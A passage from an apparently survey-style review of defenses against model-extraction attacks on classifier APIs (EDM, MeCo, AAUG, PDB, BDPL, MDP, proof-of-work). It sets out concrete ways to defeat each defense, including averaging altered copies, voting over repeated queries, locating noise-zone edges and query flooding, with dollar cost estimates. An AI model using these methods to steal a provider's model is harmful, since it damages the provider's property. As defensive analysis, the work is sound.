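Kariyappa and colleagues tested an attacker who knew how EDM works but not the secret hash. The attacker made five altered copies of each photograph by rotating, shifting, stretching and recolouring it, sent them all, and averaged the scores. If the alterations are large enough to change the hash, the average combines several members' answers and varies more smoothly than the separate answers do.

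| Victim's task | No defense | EDM, ordinary attack | EDM, averaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 90.2% | 51.3% | 72.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 34.8% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.0% | 41.2% | 51.0% |
| 17 kinds of flower | 69.9% | 30.2% | 54.8% |

Averaging recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on digits and flowers, and more than four fifths on CIFAR-100. It made the CIFAR-10 surrogate worse, perhaps because the alterations damaged such small images. Kariyappa and colleagues conclude that the attack still produces a less accurate surrogate than one trained on an undefended victim's labels. This is true on every task, but the gap on CIFAR-100 is only two points.

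They consider the fivefold increase in queries a serious obstacle, although it would add only a few hundred dollars to the attacker's bill. They also say that sending many versions of the same image might alert a detector such as PRADA.

All these averaging runs used scores. An attacker who receives only labels could count votes instead. If the API labels three copies "rose" and two "tulip", the attacker can train the surrogate on 60% rose and 40% tulip, which is more informative than a single label. It is unknown whether this would recover as much accuracy as averaging scores.

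An attacker could also build a surrogate with five branches and a learned switch between them. The hash is a network whose output stays stable under small changes to its input, so the surrogate might learn to imitate it and separate the members' answers. Kariyappa and colleagues tried larger surrogates, which made little difference on most tasks, but these had no branches or switch. An adaptive attack on EDM by an independent group is hard to find, and it would be better evidence than a test by the designers.

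### Attacks that generate their own queries

Other trained-in defenses target data-free attacks, in which the attacker starts with no images. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) describes one such attack, which uses a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images. The victim and the surrogate both classify each image. The attacker trains the surrogate to agree with the victim, and trains the generator to produce images on which they still disagree.

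To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement changes when the image changes. For the surrogate's part, the attacker can calculate this directly. For the victim's part, the attacker has to estimate it from pairs of queries:

∂ℓ/∂x ≈ (1/m) Σᵢ [ℓ(x + δμᵢ) − ℓ(x)] / δ · μᵢ

Here ℓ is the generator's loss, μᵢ is one of m random directions, and δ is a small step. This estimate is nearly useless against an API that returns only labels, because a small step rarely changes the victim's label. Attackers therefore need a different method, such as DFMS-HL, which *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* proposed.

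The results of data-free attacks also need careful reading, because the surrogate's accuracy rises and falls during the attack and the attacker has no task images with which to find the best version. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, attribute these changes in accuracy to constant shifts in the generator's images. They train the generator by meta-learning, which looks for a starting point from which a few training steps are enough to adapt. In their tests on digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the accuracy was steadier and the surrogates were better than those of the previous best data-free attack.

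### Defensive training with random noise

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2023) proposed a defense called MeCo ("memory and computation efficient") in *Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training*. A small network takes each query and some random numbers as input and generates noise, which the provider adds to the query before the victim model classifies it. The noise is meant to change the labels of the attacker's images without changing those of task images.

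The provider trains h and T together:

minimise over T and h: max over μ of E_{x∼μ}[L(T(x + h(x, ε)), y)]

subject to KL(μ ‖ μ₀) ≤ β and E_{x∼μ}‖T(x + h(x, ε)) − T(x)‖₁ ≤ τ

Here, μ₀ is the distribution of the training data, and μ is a distribution that honest customers' inputs might follow. The first constraint keeps μ close to μ₀ as measured by KL, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Because of the maximum over μ, the victim must be accurate on the hardest input distribution within that limit, which is what "distributionally robust" means. The second constraint stops the noise from changing the victim's class probabilities by more than τ on average.

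In practice, each training step has four parts:

1. The provider takes a batch of training images and alters them twice to make them harder to classify, while keeping them different from one another.
2. The network h adds noise to the altered images.
3. The provider calculates the classification loss, plus a penalty for any change that noise causes in the victim's probabilities.
4. The provider updates both networks to reduce the total.

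This objective doesn't reward wrong labels on unfamiliar inputs. A network h that added no noise would satisfy the second constraint perfectly. MeCo therefore relies on h adding stronger noise to images it never saw in training, or on the victim being less stable on those images. Wang and colleagues report that MeCo misleads attackers, but the training doesn't guarantee it.

MeCo reduced the accuracy of one surrogate from 87.4% to 51.7% when the CIFAR-10 victim returned scores, but it had a much smaller effect when the victim returned only labels. The next table shows the accuracy of surrogates with three architectures under DFMS-HL.

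| Surrogate's architecture | CIFAR-10, no defense → MeCo | CIFAR-100, no defense → MeCo |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.7% → 76.9% | 72.6% → 59.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 79.3% → 71.2% | 62.7% → 55.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 68.9% → 62.3% | 63.6% → 56.8% |

MeCo lowered the surrogate's accuracy by between 6.5 and 13.3 points under DFMS-HL, compared with almost 36 under the score-based attack. A likely reason is that MeCo's noise disrupts the estimate that the score-based attack uses to train its generator. If the two queries in a pair receive different noise, the difference between their answers no longer shows the effect of the small step. DFMS-HL doesn't use that estimate, so MeCo harms it only through wrong labels. In the same test, Prediction Poisoning and another defense that alters scores lowered surrogate accuracy by about one point at most.

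DFMS-HL also needed fewer queries, 8 million on CIFAR-10 compared with 20 million for the score-based attack. At one to two dollars per thousand, 8 million queries would still cost $8,000 to $16,000, far more than a Knockoff Nets attack. MeCo defends against the more expensive attack, but someone who can download suitable photographs has little reason to use that attack.

Wang and colleagues report that MeCo also reduces the accuracy of Knockoff Nets and Jacobian surrogates. But they found that it weakens as the attacker's queries get closer to the victim's training data, because h has learned to add only slight noise to such images.

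MeCo adds little computation. Wang and colleagues report a 1.3-fold increase in training compute, and the noise network is tiny compared with the victim model. MeCo answered queries 17 to 172 times faster than defenses that solve an optimisation problem for each query. They also report that benign accuracy fell by less than 1.5 points.

### Did MeCo's attacker know about the noise?

Wang and colleagues describe two adaptive attackers. The first knows that MeCo adds noise, so it adds its own noise to the queries and trains a second noise network alongside the surrogate. On CIFAR-10, when the API returned scores, this lowered the surrogate's accuracy from 51.7% to 25.8%. They take this as evidence that MeCo is robust, but an attacker who noticed that the extra noise lowered accuracy would leave it out.

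The second attacker ignores the scores and runs the same score-based attack on labels alone, which gave 41.2%. This figure also understates the threat, because DFMS-HL, an attack designed for labels, produced a 76.9% surrogate against the same type of victim with the same defense. Even if an API returned scores, an attacker would do better to ignore them and use DFMS-HL.

Neither attacker tries to remove the noise by repeating queries. MeCo draws new random numbers for each query, so the same image can get different labels. Suppose the noise leaves an image's label unchanged 70% of the time and otherwise always produces the same wrong label. A majority vote over five queries would then give the unchanged label 84% of the time. Sending every query five times would raise the cost of the CIFAR-10 attack to between $40,000 and $80,000, but an attacker could save money by repeating only the most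 important queries.

The provider could respond by deriving the random numbers from the image, so that identical queries get identical answers. The attacker would then have to send slightly altered copies, as in the averaging attack on EDM. MeCo doesn't appear to have been independently tested against either attack, and it predates the method of Nguyen and colleagues, so its published results may overstate how well it protects a model today.

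### Training against a simulated attacker

*Training a Secure Model Against Data-Free Model Extraction* (Wang et al., 2024) introduces AAUG (Attack-Aware and Uncertainty-Guided), a defense whose objective, unlike MeCo's, explicitly rewards unstable behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. AAUG perturbs the victim's weights instead of its inputs. During training, the provider makes these perturbations as large as possible on simulated out-of-distribution data and as small as possible on the real training data. Wang et al. report that AAUG greatly reduces surrogate accuracy in data-free attacks with either scores or labels. But the objective again assumes that attackers send images unlike those in the task, and the simulated images have to resemble what a real attacker's generator produces.

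MISLEADER, the ensemble defense from 2025, does not make that assumption. It treats the defense as two nested optimisation problems. In the inner problem, an attacker trains the best possible surrogate on the model's answers. In the outer problem, the provider adjusts the model to make that surrogate worse while keeping the answers to honest queries accurate. The provider can't know the real attacker's queries, so it uses altered versions of the training images instead. The defense then uses several models to answer queries.

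MISLEADER's theory includes generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. It also relates the risk of extraction to the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one distribution has to move to become another.

When attackers and honest customers send the same images, this kind of defense can do little if the API returns only labels. Both groups get wrong labels equally often, as with Adaptive Misinformation, and there are no scores to distort instead. MISLEADER should therefore help more when an API returns scores than when it returns only labels, unless the attacker's images differ from those of honest customers.

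The inner problem also has to assume a way of training the surrogate. A model that defeats ordinary training might be less effective against Black-Box Dissector's self-training, which worked well despite Adaptive Misinformation's wrong labels. Independent tests against that kind of attacker are hard to find. MISLEADER, like any ensemble, also requires the provider to train and store several models.

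### Moving the boundary and adding a class

PDB ("Protecting Decision Boundaries") retrains the victim model in two ways to change the shape of its decision regions. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A new model stealing defense based on DNN retraining* that attacks searching for the boundary often use queries that resemble honest ones, so a defense shouldn't depend on telling the two apart.

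First, the provider adds an input gradient penalty to the training loss. In its usual form, such a loss is

L(f(x), y) + λ · ‖∇ₓ L(f(x), y)‖²

The gradient measures how quickly the loss rises as the image changes. If the penalty makes the loss rise more slowly around a training image, the image has to change more before its label does, so the boundary is farther away. For example, if the correct class leads the next one by 2 points and each unit of change in the image reduces the lead by at most 4 points, the boundary is at least 0.5 units away. Halving that maximum rate doubles the minimum distance to 1 unit.

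Second, the provider relabels training samples near the boundary as a new class with its own output neuron. A ten-class model then has eleven outputs, and the eleventh covers the strips between the original classes. An attacker who searches for the point where "cat" becomes "dog" reaches one of these strips first.

PDB usually returns the model's normal prediction but flips the label in a small number of cases. Customers of a ten-class service don't expect an eleventh answer, so PDB presumably returns an ordinary label in place of the new class. The protection against Knockoff Nets would then depend on how many of the attacker's photographs fall in the strips. That number could be large because an off-task photograph often gets similar scores for several classes, but a photograph well inside the "cat" region would still get the label "cat".

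PDB needs no separate module to answer queries, and its one extra output adds almost no computation. Training takes more computation because a gradient penalty usually requires an additional pass through the network at each step. Zhang and colleagues report that PDB outperforms leading defenses. An attacker who knows about the extra class might look for places where labels change back and forth, discard those queries and train on the rest. No one seems to have independently tested PDB against such an attacker.

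## Does flipping labels near the decision boundary hide it?

PDB retrains the victim to change its boundary. A provider can also leave the victim unchanged and make its answers unreliable near the boundary. *BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) proposes doing this with a boundary differentially private layer, a filter between the victim and the API. The layer randomly flips some labels for queries close to the boundary and passes on all others unchanged. It doesn't look for suspicious clients, so splitting queries across accounts doesn't help the attacker.

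Zheng and colleagues claim that an attacker can't learn the boundary to a chosen precision "no matter how many queries are issued to the prediction API". That would be valuable, because more queries help an attacker against most of the defenses described so far. But the guarantee behind the claim covers only two answers at a time, and an attacker can combine thousands.

### Finding the queries near the boundary

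The provider first chooses a width Δ, and every input closer to the boundary than Δ is in the sensitive zone. In most of the experiments, features range from −1 to 1 and Δ is 1/8.

A neural network's boundary has no simple formula, so BDPL checks whether a query is in the zone by testing altered copies of it. It changes one feature at a time, raising it by Δ in one copy and lowering it by Δ in another, and gets the victim's label for each copy. A query with d features therefore has 2d altered copies, called corner points. If any corner point gets a different label from the query, the query is in the zone.

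Suppose a victim model with two features labels a query "positive" when x₁ + 2x₂ is above 1. For the query (0.5, 0.3), the sum is 1.1, so the label is positive. Lowering x₁ by 1/8 reduces the sum to 0.975 and changes the label, so this query is sensitive. For (0.5, 0.4), the sum is 1.3 and stays at or above 1.05 at every corner point, so BDPL returns the true label.

The test is exact if the boundary is nearly flat around the query and the provider uses L1 distance, which sums the changes across features. With Euclidean distance, a changed label still proves that the query is in the zone, but the test can miss sensitive queries. For example, if the boundary is x₁ + x₂ = 1, the query (0.6, 0.55) is only 0.106 from it in a straight line, yet no corner point changes the label. Under Euclidean distance, the test therefore avoids false positives but not false negatives, although Zheng and colleagues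 write that it has no false negatives. The two distances can differ by a factor of up to √d for d features, which is 28 for an MNIST digit.

The test also needs more predictions as the input's dimension grows. BDPL can stop as soon as one corner point changes the label, so queries outside the zone need the most predictions, and Zheng and colleagues expect most honest queries to be outside it. An MNIST digit needs up to 1,568 extra predictions and a CIFAR-10 photograph up to 6,144. In a longer version of the work, *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues reduce this number by testing a sample of the features. They concede that corner points may behave unexpectedly for images, and suggest running the test on a hidden layer with fewer dimensions or using the victim's gradients instead.

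### How often BDPL flips a label

The flipping method comes from randomized response, a survey technique that Warner proposed in 1965. Someone answering a sensitive yes-or-no question uses a random device that sometimes makes them give the wrong answer. A "yes" then proves little about any one person, but the researcher knows how often the device causes a wrong answer, so they can still estimate how many people would truthfully say yes.

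BDPL needs a rule for how often to flip, and Zheng and colleagues base it on differential privacy. In its ordinary form, differential privacy limits how much the output of a computation can depend on one record in a dataset. A number ε, called the privacy budget, sets the limit, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Boundary differential privacy applies a similar limit to what two answers reveal about whether two queries have the same true label. If y₁ and y₂ are the true labels of any two queries in the zone, and A(y₁) and A(y₂) are the answers the API returns, the definition requires

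e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[y₁ = y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] / Pr[y₁ ≠ y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] ≤ e^ε

Let p be the probability that BDPL keeps a label. Suppose that two answers match. If the true labels match too, BDPL kept both or flipped both, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². If the true labels differ, it flipped exactly one, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Setting the ratio of these two to e^ε and solving for p gives the flip probability:

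1 − p = 1/2 − √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

At ε = 1, the square root is 2.53 and the denominator is 7.44, so the flip probability is 0.5 − 0.34 = 0.16. At ε = 0.01, the probability is 0.5 − 0.035, or about 0.46. The last column of the table shows how many independent answers to the same question an attacker needs for a majority vote to be right 95% of the time.

| ε | Flip probability | Answers needed for 95% confidence |
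|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.46 | about 540 |
| 0.16 | 0.36 | about 31 |
| 0.64 | 0.22 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 5 |

At ε = 1, the majority of five randomized answers to the same query is wrong only about 3% of the time. To prevent this averaging, BDPL stores each randomized answer and returns it whenever anyone repeats the exact query.

### More than two classes

With more than two classes, BDPL has to choose which wrong label to return. In Zheng and colleagues' longer version, it chooses by a vote among the labels of the corner points whose labels changed. If most of these points are labeled "dog" for a query that the victim labels "cat", "dog" becomes the counter class, and BDPL returns it with the flip probability given above. The guarantee then applies separately to the boundary between each pair of classes.

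Zheng and colleagues note that this could concentrate the noise on particular pairs of classes. A wrong answer can also reveal the runner-up class to an attacker, which Black-Box Dissector needs extra queries to find. An attacker who sends several slight variations of a photograph and gets both "cat" and "dog" back learns that the photograph lies near the boundary between those two classes.

### The extraction experiments

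Zheng and colleagues first tested BDPL on two datasets. The victim model classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous in one, and uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 in the other. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, which has a flat boundary, and a small neural network with 20 hidden neurons.

The attacker in the BDPL experiments uses line search, starting with two inputs that have different labels and querying points on the line between them to close in on the boundary. The attacker also knows the victim's architecture and training settings. With Δ = 1/8 and ε = 0.01, BDPL lowered agreement by up to 12 percentage points but had little effect during the first 5,000 queries. These figures are for sensitive queries, so the loss of agreement over all inputs was probably smaller.

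BDPL hid the boundary better than flipping labels everywhere. On the mushroom data, Zheng and colleagues compared BDPL with uniform flipping, at a rate chosen to give the surrogate the same overall agreement. The surrogate's agreement on sensitive queries was 5 to 7 points lower under BDPL. Flipping labels only near the boundary therefore concentrates the surrogate's errors there, which matters most if the attacker wants to craft adversarial examples.

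The zone's width affected agreement more than ε did. Widening the zone from 1/64 to 1/8 lowered agreement by up to 12 points for logistic regression and 10 for neural networks. Reducing ε from 0.64 to 0.01 lowered it by at most 4 points, even though this raises the flip probability from 0.22 to 0.46. A surrogate that relied on each label individually would have lost much more agreement, so ordinary training probably averages out some of the flips.

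In the longer version, Zheng and colleagues tested BDPL against ActiveThief on two larger victims, which classified MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They used ε = 0.01 and a slightly wider zone of 1/7. BDPL lowered agreement by 1.5 points on both tasks when the attacker chose photographs at random, and by 4 points on MNIST and 2.7 on CIFAR-10 when the attacker chose photographs near the surrogate's boundary. BDPL does little against natural-data attacks like this one because many of their queries are outside the zone and get correct labels. Zheng and colleagues reply that natural data are easy to find only for some tasks, such as image and text classification, and that an attacker would struggle to obtain genetic data.

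They also tested a version without a fixed zone, in which the flip probability falls gradually with distance from the boundary. This version replaces ε with ε times the query's distance divided by Δ. With ε = 0.16 and Δ = 1/8, the flip probability is close to 0.5 at the boundary, 0.36 at a distance of 1/8 and 0.12 at a distance of 1. This lowered agreement on logistic regression by up to 4 points more than the fixed-zone version did, but any query can now get a wrong answer.

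### Does protection hold for any number of queries?

Zheng and colleagues support their claim about unlimited queries partly with graphs in which agreement levelled off before 5,000 queries in most runs and by 20,000 at the latest. They conclude that BDPL places a theoretical upper bound on agreement. A curve that flattens during one attack doesn't establish such a bound, because a different attack or a much larger budget might raise agreement further.

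The definition doesn't establish it either, since it limits only what two answers reveal. With ordinary differential privacy, the losses add up, so two computations that each have a budget of ε can together use up 2ε (Demelius, Kern and Trügler, 2023, *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning*). A provider that protects its training data by adding noise to a model's predictions has to limit how many it gives, because each one uses more of the budget, but BDPL has no such limit.

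Zheng and colleagues' proof also assumes that, before seeing any answers, the attacker thinks two queries are equally likely to have the same label or different ones. This is unrealistic for queries that are close together. If two inputs differ by a thousandth in one feature, the attacker might put the odds that they share a label at 99 to 1. Even random answers would leave the odds at 99 to 1, far above the limit of about 1.01 (e^0.01) that the definition sets at ε = 0.01. So for neighbouring queries, the guarantee can at most describe how much two answers change the attacker's opinion.

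An attacker can therefore get around the cache by sending slightly altered copies of a query, as in the averaging attack on EDM. The copies have the same true label unless the boundary runs between them. At ε = 0.01, 540 copies are enough to find that label with 95% confidence. They cost between $0.54 and $1.08 at the prices Orekondy and colleagues cite. The provider could round each query before looking it up, so that close copies share one stored answer. The attacker would then have to space the copies further apart, but this makes the vote over their labels less reliable only where the boundary is very close to the query.

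SEAT, which counts pairs of near-identical queries to detect attacks, could help here because taking a vote among close copies creates many such pairs. Combining it with BDPL would force the attacker to use more accounts or spread the queries out.

### Averaging without close copies

An attacker who spreads queries across many inputs can still average out the noise, because training a surrogate combines their labels. A logistic regression on the mushroom data has 114 parameters (113 weights and a constant). Thousands of noisy labels all influence those parameters, and independent errors in opposite directions largely cancel.

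Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, relate extraction to active learning, in which a learner chooses the inputs to have labelled. Some active-learning methods can still find a flat boundary when each label is independently wrong with a probability q below one half. The number of queries they need grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2q)².

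For BDPL, this factor is about 2.2 at ε = 1 and 200 at ε = 0.01. If an attacker sends 20,000 queries, all in the zone, the answers are worth about as much as 9,200 correct labels at ε = 1, but only about 100 at ε = 0.01. This may explain why agreement seemed to level off in Zheng and colleagues' tests. To make up for the noise at ε = 0.01, the attacker would need about 4 million queries, costing $4,000 to $8,000. BDPL at this setting can therefore make extraction much more expensive, at least for an attacker who depends on queries near the boundary.

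*A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022) studies the case where the attacker can get unlimited answers. Its first result covers a provider that flips labels in some region with a probability of exactly one half. Suppose another model gives the opposite label everywhere in that region and agrees with the victim everywhere else. Both models fit the API's answers equally well, so an attacker who looks for the model with the fewest errors can't tell which is the victim. If 10% of queries fall in the region, honest customers get wrong answers 5% of the time. The attacker has to guess between the two models and ends up with either a perfect surrogate or one that is wrong on 10% of inputs, so their average error is also 5%.

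The paper's second result is that if the flip probability is below one half, the attacker can recover the victim model exactly by choosing the model with the fewest errors.

Xian and colleagues treat BDPL as an example of the first result because its flip probability is close to one half. They give it as 0.48 at ε = 0.01, although the formula gives 0.46. They found in Zheng and colleagues' published figures that after 1,000 queries, about 90% of the API's answers were correct and the surrogate's agreement was about 62%. As the number of queries rose to 20,000, both moved towards 80%, which fits the first result. But BDPL's flip probability is below one half for every ε above 0, so the second result describes it better. With 20,000 queries, an attacker may have too little data to tell 0.46 from 0.5.

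### Finding the edges of the zone

Even a flip probability of exactly one half might not hide the boundary, because an attacker can look for the zone where labels are flipped instead of choosing the model with the fewest errors. BDPL always returns the victim's label outside the zone, but its answers vary inside it, so an attacker can test a point by sending ten slightly different copies of it. At ε = 0.01, all ten answers would match inside the zone only about 0.24% of the time, so the attacker can be fairly sure that a point with ten matching answers is outside.

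The attacker can then follow a line from one class to the other and find where the answers start to vary and where they stop. Where the boundary is flat, it lies halfway between these two edges. Seven rounds of halving the search interval locate an edge to within 1/128 of the line's length. Finding both edges takes about 140 queries, far fewer than a majority vote at each point would need. More noise makes this attack easier, because the answers vary more between the edges.

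The version without a fixed zone has no edges, but its flip probability depends on a query's distance from the boundary. An attacker can estimate that distance, which a hard label would normally hide, by counting how often the answers to near-identical queries disagree.

Zheng and colleagues don't test an attacker who looks for edges or measures flip rates. Both methods need inputs that can change by tiny amounts, such as images or physical measurements. They would be harder to use against an API that accepts only yes-or-no inputs. Curved boundaries would also make the halfway point less accurate.

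### Query flooding

The best-known attack on BDPL is the query-flooding parameter duplication attack, described by Li, Li and colleagues (2020) in *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism*. Copying a linear model with n features takes n + 1 suitable queries and the model's exact output for each. The attacker sends each query r times, averages the answers to reduce the noise, and solves the resulting equations for the n weights and the constant.

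The equations are written for numerical outputs. Averaging BDPL's labels at one point reveals the true label but no score, so the attacker presumably has to use the recovered labels to train a surrogate or search for the boundary.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on logistic regressions protected by BDPL, with ε = 1 and Δ = 1/8. The table shows the surrogate's agreement with the victim.

| Queries | Mushrooms | Irises | Bank customers |
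|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61% | 62% | 67% |
| 5,000 | 75% | 81% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 81% | 88% | 88% |
| 15,000 | 82% | 84% | 86% |
| 20,000 | 88% | 88% | 88% |

*Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020), partly by the same researchers, describes an attacker who chooses r during the attack. The attacker starts with two copies of each query and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the true answer, then doubles the number of copies and tries again if the interval is too wide. Against BDPL with the same settings, surrogates for four datasets had accuracy and agreement with the victim both over 80%. This was close to the result with no defense, for both logistic regressions and neural networks.

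These experiments show that an attacker can remove noise with a fixed flip probability by repeating queries, but they overstate the danger to BDPL in two ways. First, the attack needs a new noisy answer for each repeat, and BDPL returns the cached answer instead. Li and colleagues dismiss blocking duplicate queries as impractical, but this objection doesn't apply to BDPL, which still answers them. Second, at ε = 1 only 16% of labels in the zone are wrong, whereas Zheng and colleagues' main experiments used ε = 0.01, which adds more noise. Removing that much noise would take about 90 times as many queries.

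Detectors might also flag the flood of repeated queries. Yan and colleagues leave PRADA out of their comparison because an ideal attack needs only n + 1 queries, too few for PRADA's test. But the flood contains many more, and every repeat is at distance 0 from an earlier query. With hundreds of zeros, the distribution of distances would look nothing like a bell curve, so PRADA would probably raise an alarm.

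### Adding more noise as information leaks

Yan and colleagues' own defense, monitoring-based differential privacy (MDP), increases the noise as a client learns more about the victim. It can use BDPL to flip the labels, but it chooses a new ε for each query.

A component called Monitor estimates how much the client has learned. It combines each query with its answer and measures how strongly the result correlates with the victim's training data. It then subtracts the part that correlates with the client's earlier queries, so repeating a query should add little to the total. For each class, Monitor divides the information the client has gained by the information in the training data. It averages these shares, giving more weight to common classes.

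Extraction Warning, the earlier monitor based on decision trees, estimates a similar quantity. Yan and colleagues compared the two during a flooding attack on a spam classifier with 46 features. With 17 copies of each query, a total of 799 queries, the surrogate's agreement with the classifier was 69.9%. Monitor estimated 60.7% and Extraction Warning estimated 29.5%. With 36 copies, agreement was 89.9%, while Monitor estimated 82.4% and Extraction Warning 60.0%. A provider that wanted to react at 60% would have reacted much earlier with Monitor, though still somewhat late because Monitor also underestimated agreement.

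MDP turns the estimate into a privacy budget for the next answer:

εᵢ = √(p · (L_t − Lᵢ)), where p = 9ε² / (4L_t³)

Lᵢ is the information that has leaked so far, L_t is the most the provider will tolerate, and ε is the total budget. In Yan and colleagues' example curve, εᵢ starts at 1, which gives a flip probability of 0.16 under BDPL's formula. The probability rises to 0.21 when half the tolerated information has leaked, 0.30 at nine tenths and 0.50 at the limit. MDP also subtracts each εᵢ from the total budget and recalculates the curve from the remainder. This brings MDP closer to ordinary differential privacy, where every answer uses up some of the budget.

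In the experiments, MDP held the surrogate's accuracy between 50% and 60%, where guessing between two equally common classes would give 50%. This result is surprisingly strong because BDPL doesn't change labels outside the zone, and Zheng and colleagues' surrogates still reached about 80% agreement when labels inside it were flipped with probability 0.46. Raising that probability to 0.50 should make only a modest difference. MDP may have added noise to more of the answers, or the attack's queries may have been concentrated near the boundary. In a separate test, at least 84% of the service's answers to honest users remained correct, so an attacker who sent similar queries and trained an ordinary classifier on the answers might well do better than 60%.

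Li and colleagues' high-dimensional Gaussian mechanism sorts incoming queries into random groups, chooses a different privacy budget for each group, and adds noise to both the queries and the outputs. Agreement between the stolen model and the original stayed around 50% however many queries the attacker sent, while the service remained about 86% accurate. The experiment shows that the defense stops equation-solving attacks, but not whether it stops attacks that learn from the mostly correct labels.

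MDP is also vulnerable to an attacker with many accounts if it keeps a separate budget for each. It adds the least noise to an account's first queries, so every new account gives the attacker more fairly reliable answers. If all customers share one budget, honest customers get worse answers as other people's queries use it up. Yan and colleagues suggest that Monitor could measure what colluding clients have learned together, but leave the defense against collusion to the design of the service. They acknowledge that MDP mainly slows extraction and works less well for models with many features.

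An attacker who needs only a few labels can often ignore the noise. Podhajski and colleagues' attack on graph neural networks succeeded with 100 queries, and they report that it remained effective with 10% of the labels flipped. By the rough rule above, 100 labels with random errors at that rate are worth about 64 correct ones. An attacker who already has a good encoder and data from the victim's task can probably manage with those, or send about 56 more queries to make up the difference.

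## Can proof-of-work or pricing make extraction too expensive?

Flipped and misleading labels can reach honest users too. A provider can instead leave every label unchanged and require clients to spend more computation, money or time to get it. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a defense that requires the client's computer to solve a puzzle before the API returns a label. The puzzles get harder for clients whose queries seem to reveal more about the model. The defense doesn't alter the model's answers, so it works equally well when the API returns only hard labels.

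Proof-of-work comes from email. In 1993, Dwork and Naor proposed that senders perform a small computation for each message, which would hardly affect ordinary users but would slow down a spammer sending millions. Model extraction is harder to deter this way because a business customer may send more queries than an attacker. A puzzle of fixed difficulty would burden both, so the difficulty has to depend on what the client sends.

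### The hash puzzle

The puzzle is a version of HashCash, which Bitcoin also uses for mining. A hash function turns any text into a string of bits that nobody can predict without computing it. The server sends the client a challenge, and the client tries suffixes until the hash of the challenge plus the suffix begins with k zeros. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, or about a million for k = 20, but the server can check the solution with a single hash.

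The original HashCash counts zeros in hexadecimal, where each extra zero multiplies the work by 16. Dziedzic and colleagues report that five zeros usually took less than a second, while seven could take 511 seconds. They count binary zeros instead, so each extra zero only doubles the work.

### Estimating what a client has learned

The provider measures leakage with PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which splits the victim's training data into separate parts and trains a "teacher" model on each. The teachers then vote on the class of each query. If nearly all agree, the answer hardly depends on any one part of the data, so it reveals little about individual training examples. If the vote is close, a few examples could have decided it.

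PATE adds random noise to the vote counts and bounds the probability that the noise changes the winner:

½ · Σ_{i≠i*} erfc((n_{i*} − n_i) / 2σ)

Here n_i is the number of votes for class i, i* is the winning class, σ is the size of the noise, and erfc is a function that falls quickly towards 0 as its input grows. Suppose 250 teachers vote with σ = 10, the setting for digits. If "7" beats "1" by 240 votes to 10, the probability is practically zero. If "7" gets 130 votes, "1" gets 110 and another class gets 10, the probability is about 8%. A higher probability means the query has a higher privacy loss, and the provider adds up these losses for each client. The provider uses the teachers only to measure leakage and still gives the client the victim model's label.

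Privacy cost is an imperfect measure of how useful a label is to an attacker. The label for a clear photograph of a cat reveals little about any particular training image, but it still helps an attacker train a cat classifier.

### From leakage to difficulty

The provider sets each puzzle in three steps:

1. It fits a straight line to honest clients' records, which predicts their total privacy cost after any number of queries.
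2. It finds the difference x between this prediction and the client's actual total, ignoring the sign.
3. It sets the expected solving time to aˣ, with a = 1.0075, and uses a second fitted line to convert this time into a number of zeros.

If the result is in seconds, a client who matches the prediction waits one second. A difference of 93 from the prediction doubles the wait, and a difference of 1,000 raises it to 29 minutes. Because the formula ignores the sign of the difference, clients whose queries leak less than predicted also get harder puzzles.

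The published formula doesn't fully explain the reported times. An attacker who sent 10,000 ImageNet photographs to the digit classifier ended with a difference of 2,725. The formula gives a wait of about 22 years for that difference, but the whole attack took less than six hours, so the tested version probably capped the difficulty.

### Overhead for attackers and honest users

Dziedzic and colleagues simulated honest users with random task images that the victim hadn't seen in training. They also ran several attacks, including CopyCat and MixMatch. CopyCat sends unrelated photographs, as Knockoff Nets does, but trains only on labels. MixMatch combines labelled task images with an equal number of unlabelled ones and estimates the missing labels from the surrogate's own predictions, as Black-Box Dissector's self-training does.

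Each cell shows how many times longer querying took with puzzles, followed by the accuracy of a surrogate trained on the answers. The data-free attack used scores, and the other rows need only labels.

| Client | Queries | Digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | Task images | 1.14×, 98.4% | 1.03×, 95.6% | 1.23×, 65.7% |
| MixMatch | Task images | 1.14×, 99.5% | 1.03×, 97.2% | 1.24×, 91.7% |
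| Jacobian-based augmentation | Altered task images | 1.24×, 81.4% | 7.7×, 26.0% | 1.35×, 30.5% |
| Data-free attack | Generated images | 19×, 95.2% | 4.8×, 95.3% | 9.2×, 87.2% |
| CopyCat | Unrelated photographs | 289×, 92.7% | 40×, 87.6% | 174×, 78.1% |

According to the abstract, proof-of-work increases the computation required by up to 100 times for attackers and up to 2 times for regular users. The 100-fold figure is too low for CopyCat on two of the three tasks and far too high for the other attacks. MixMatch produced the best surrogate on every task, and its queries took no longer than an honest user's, apart from rounding. On CIFAR-10, its 8,000 queries took 163 seconds.

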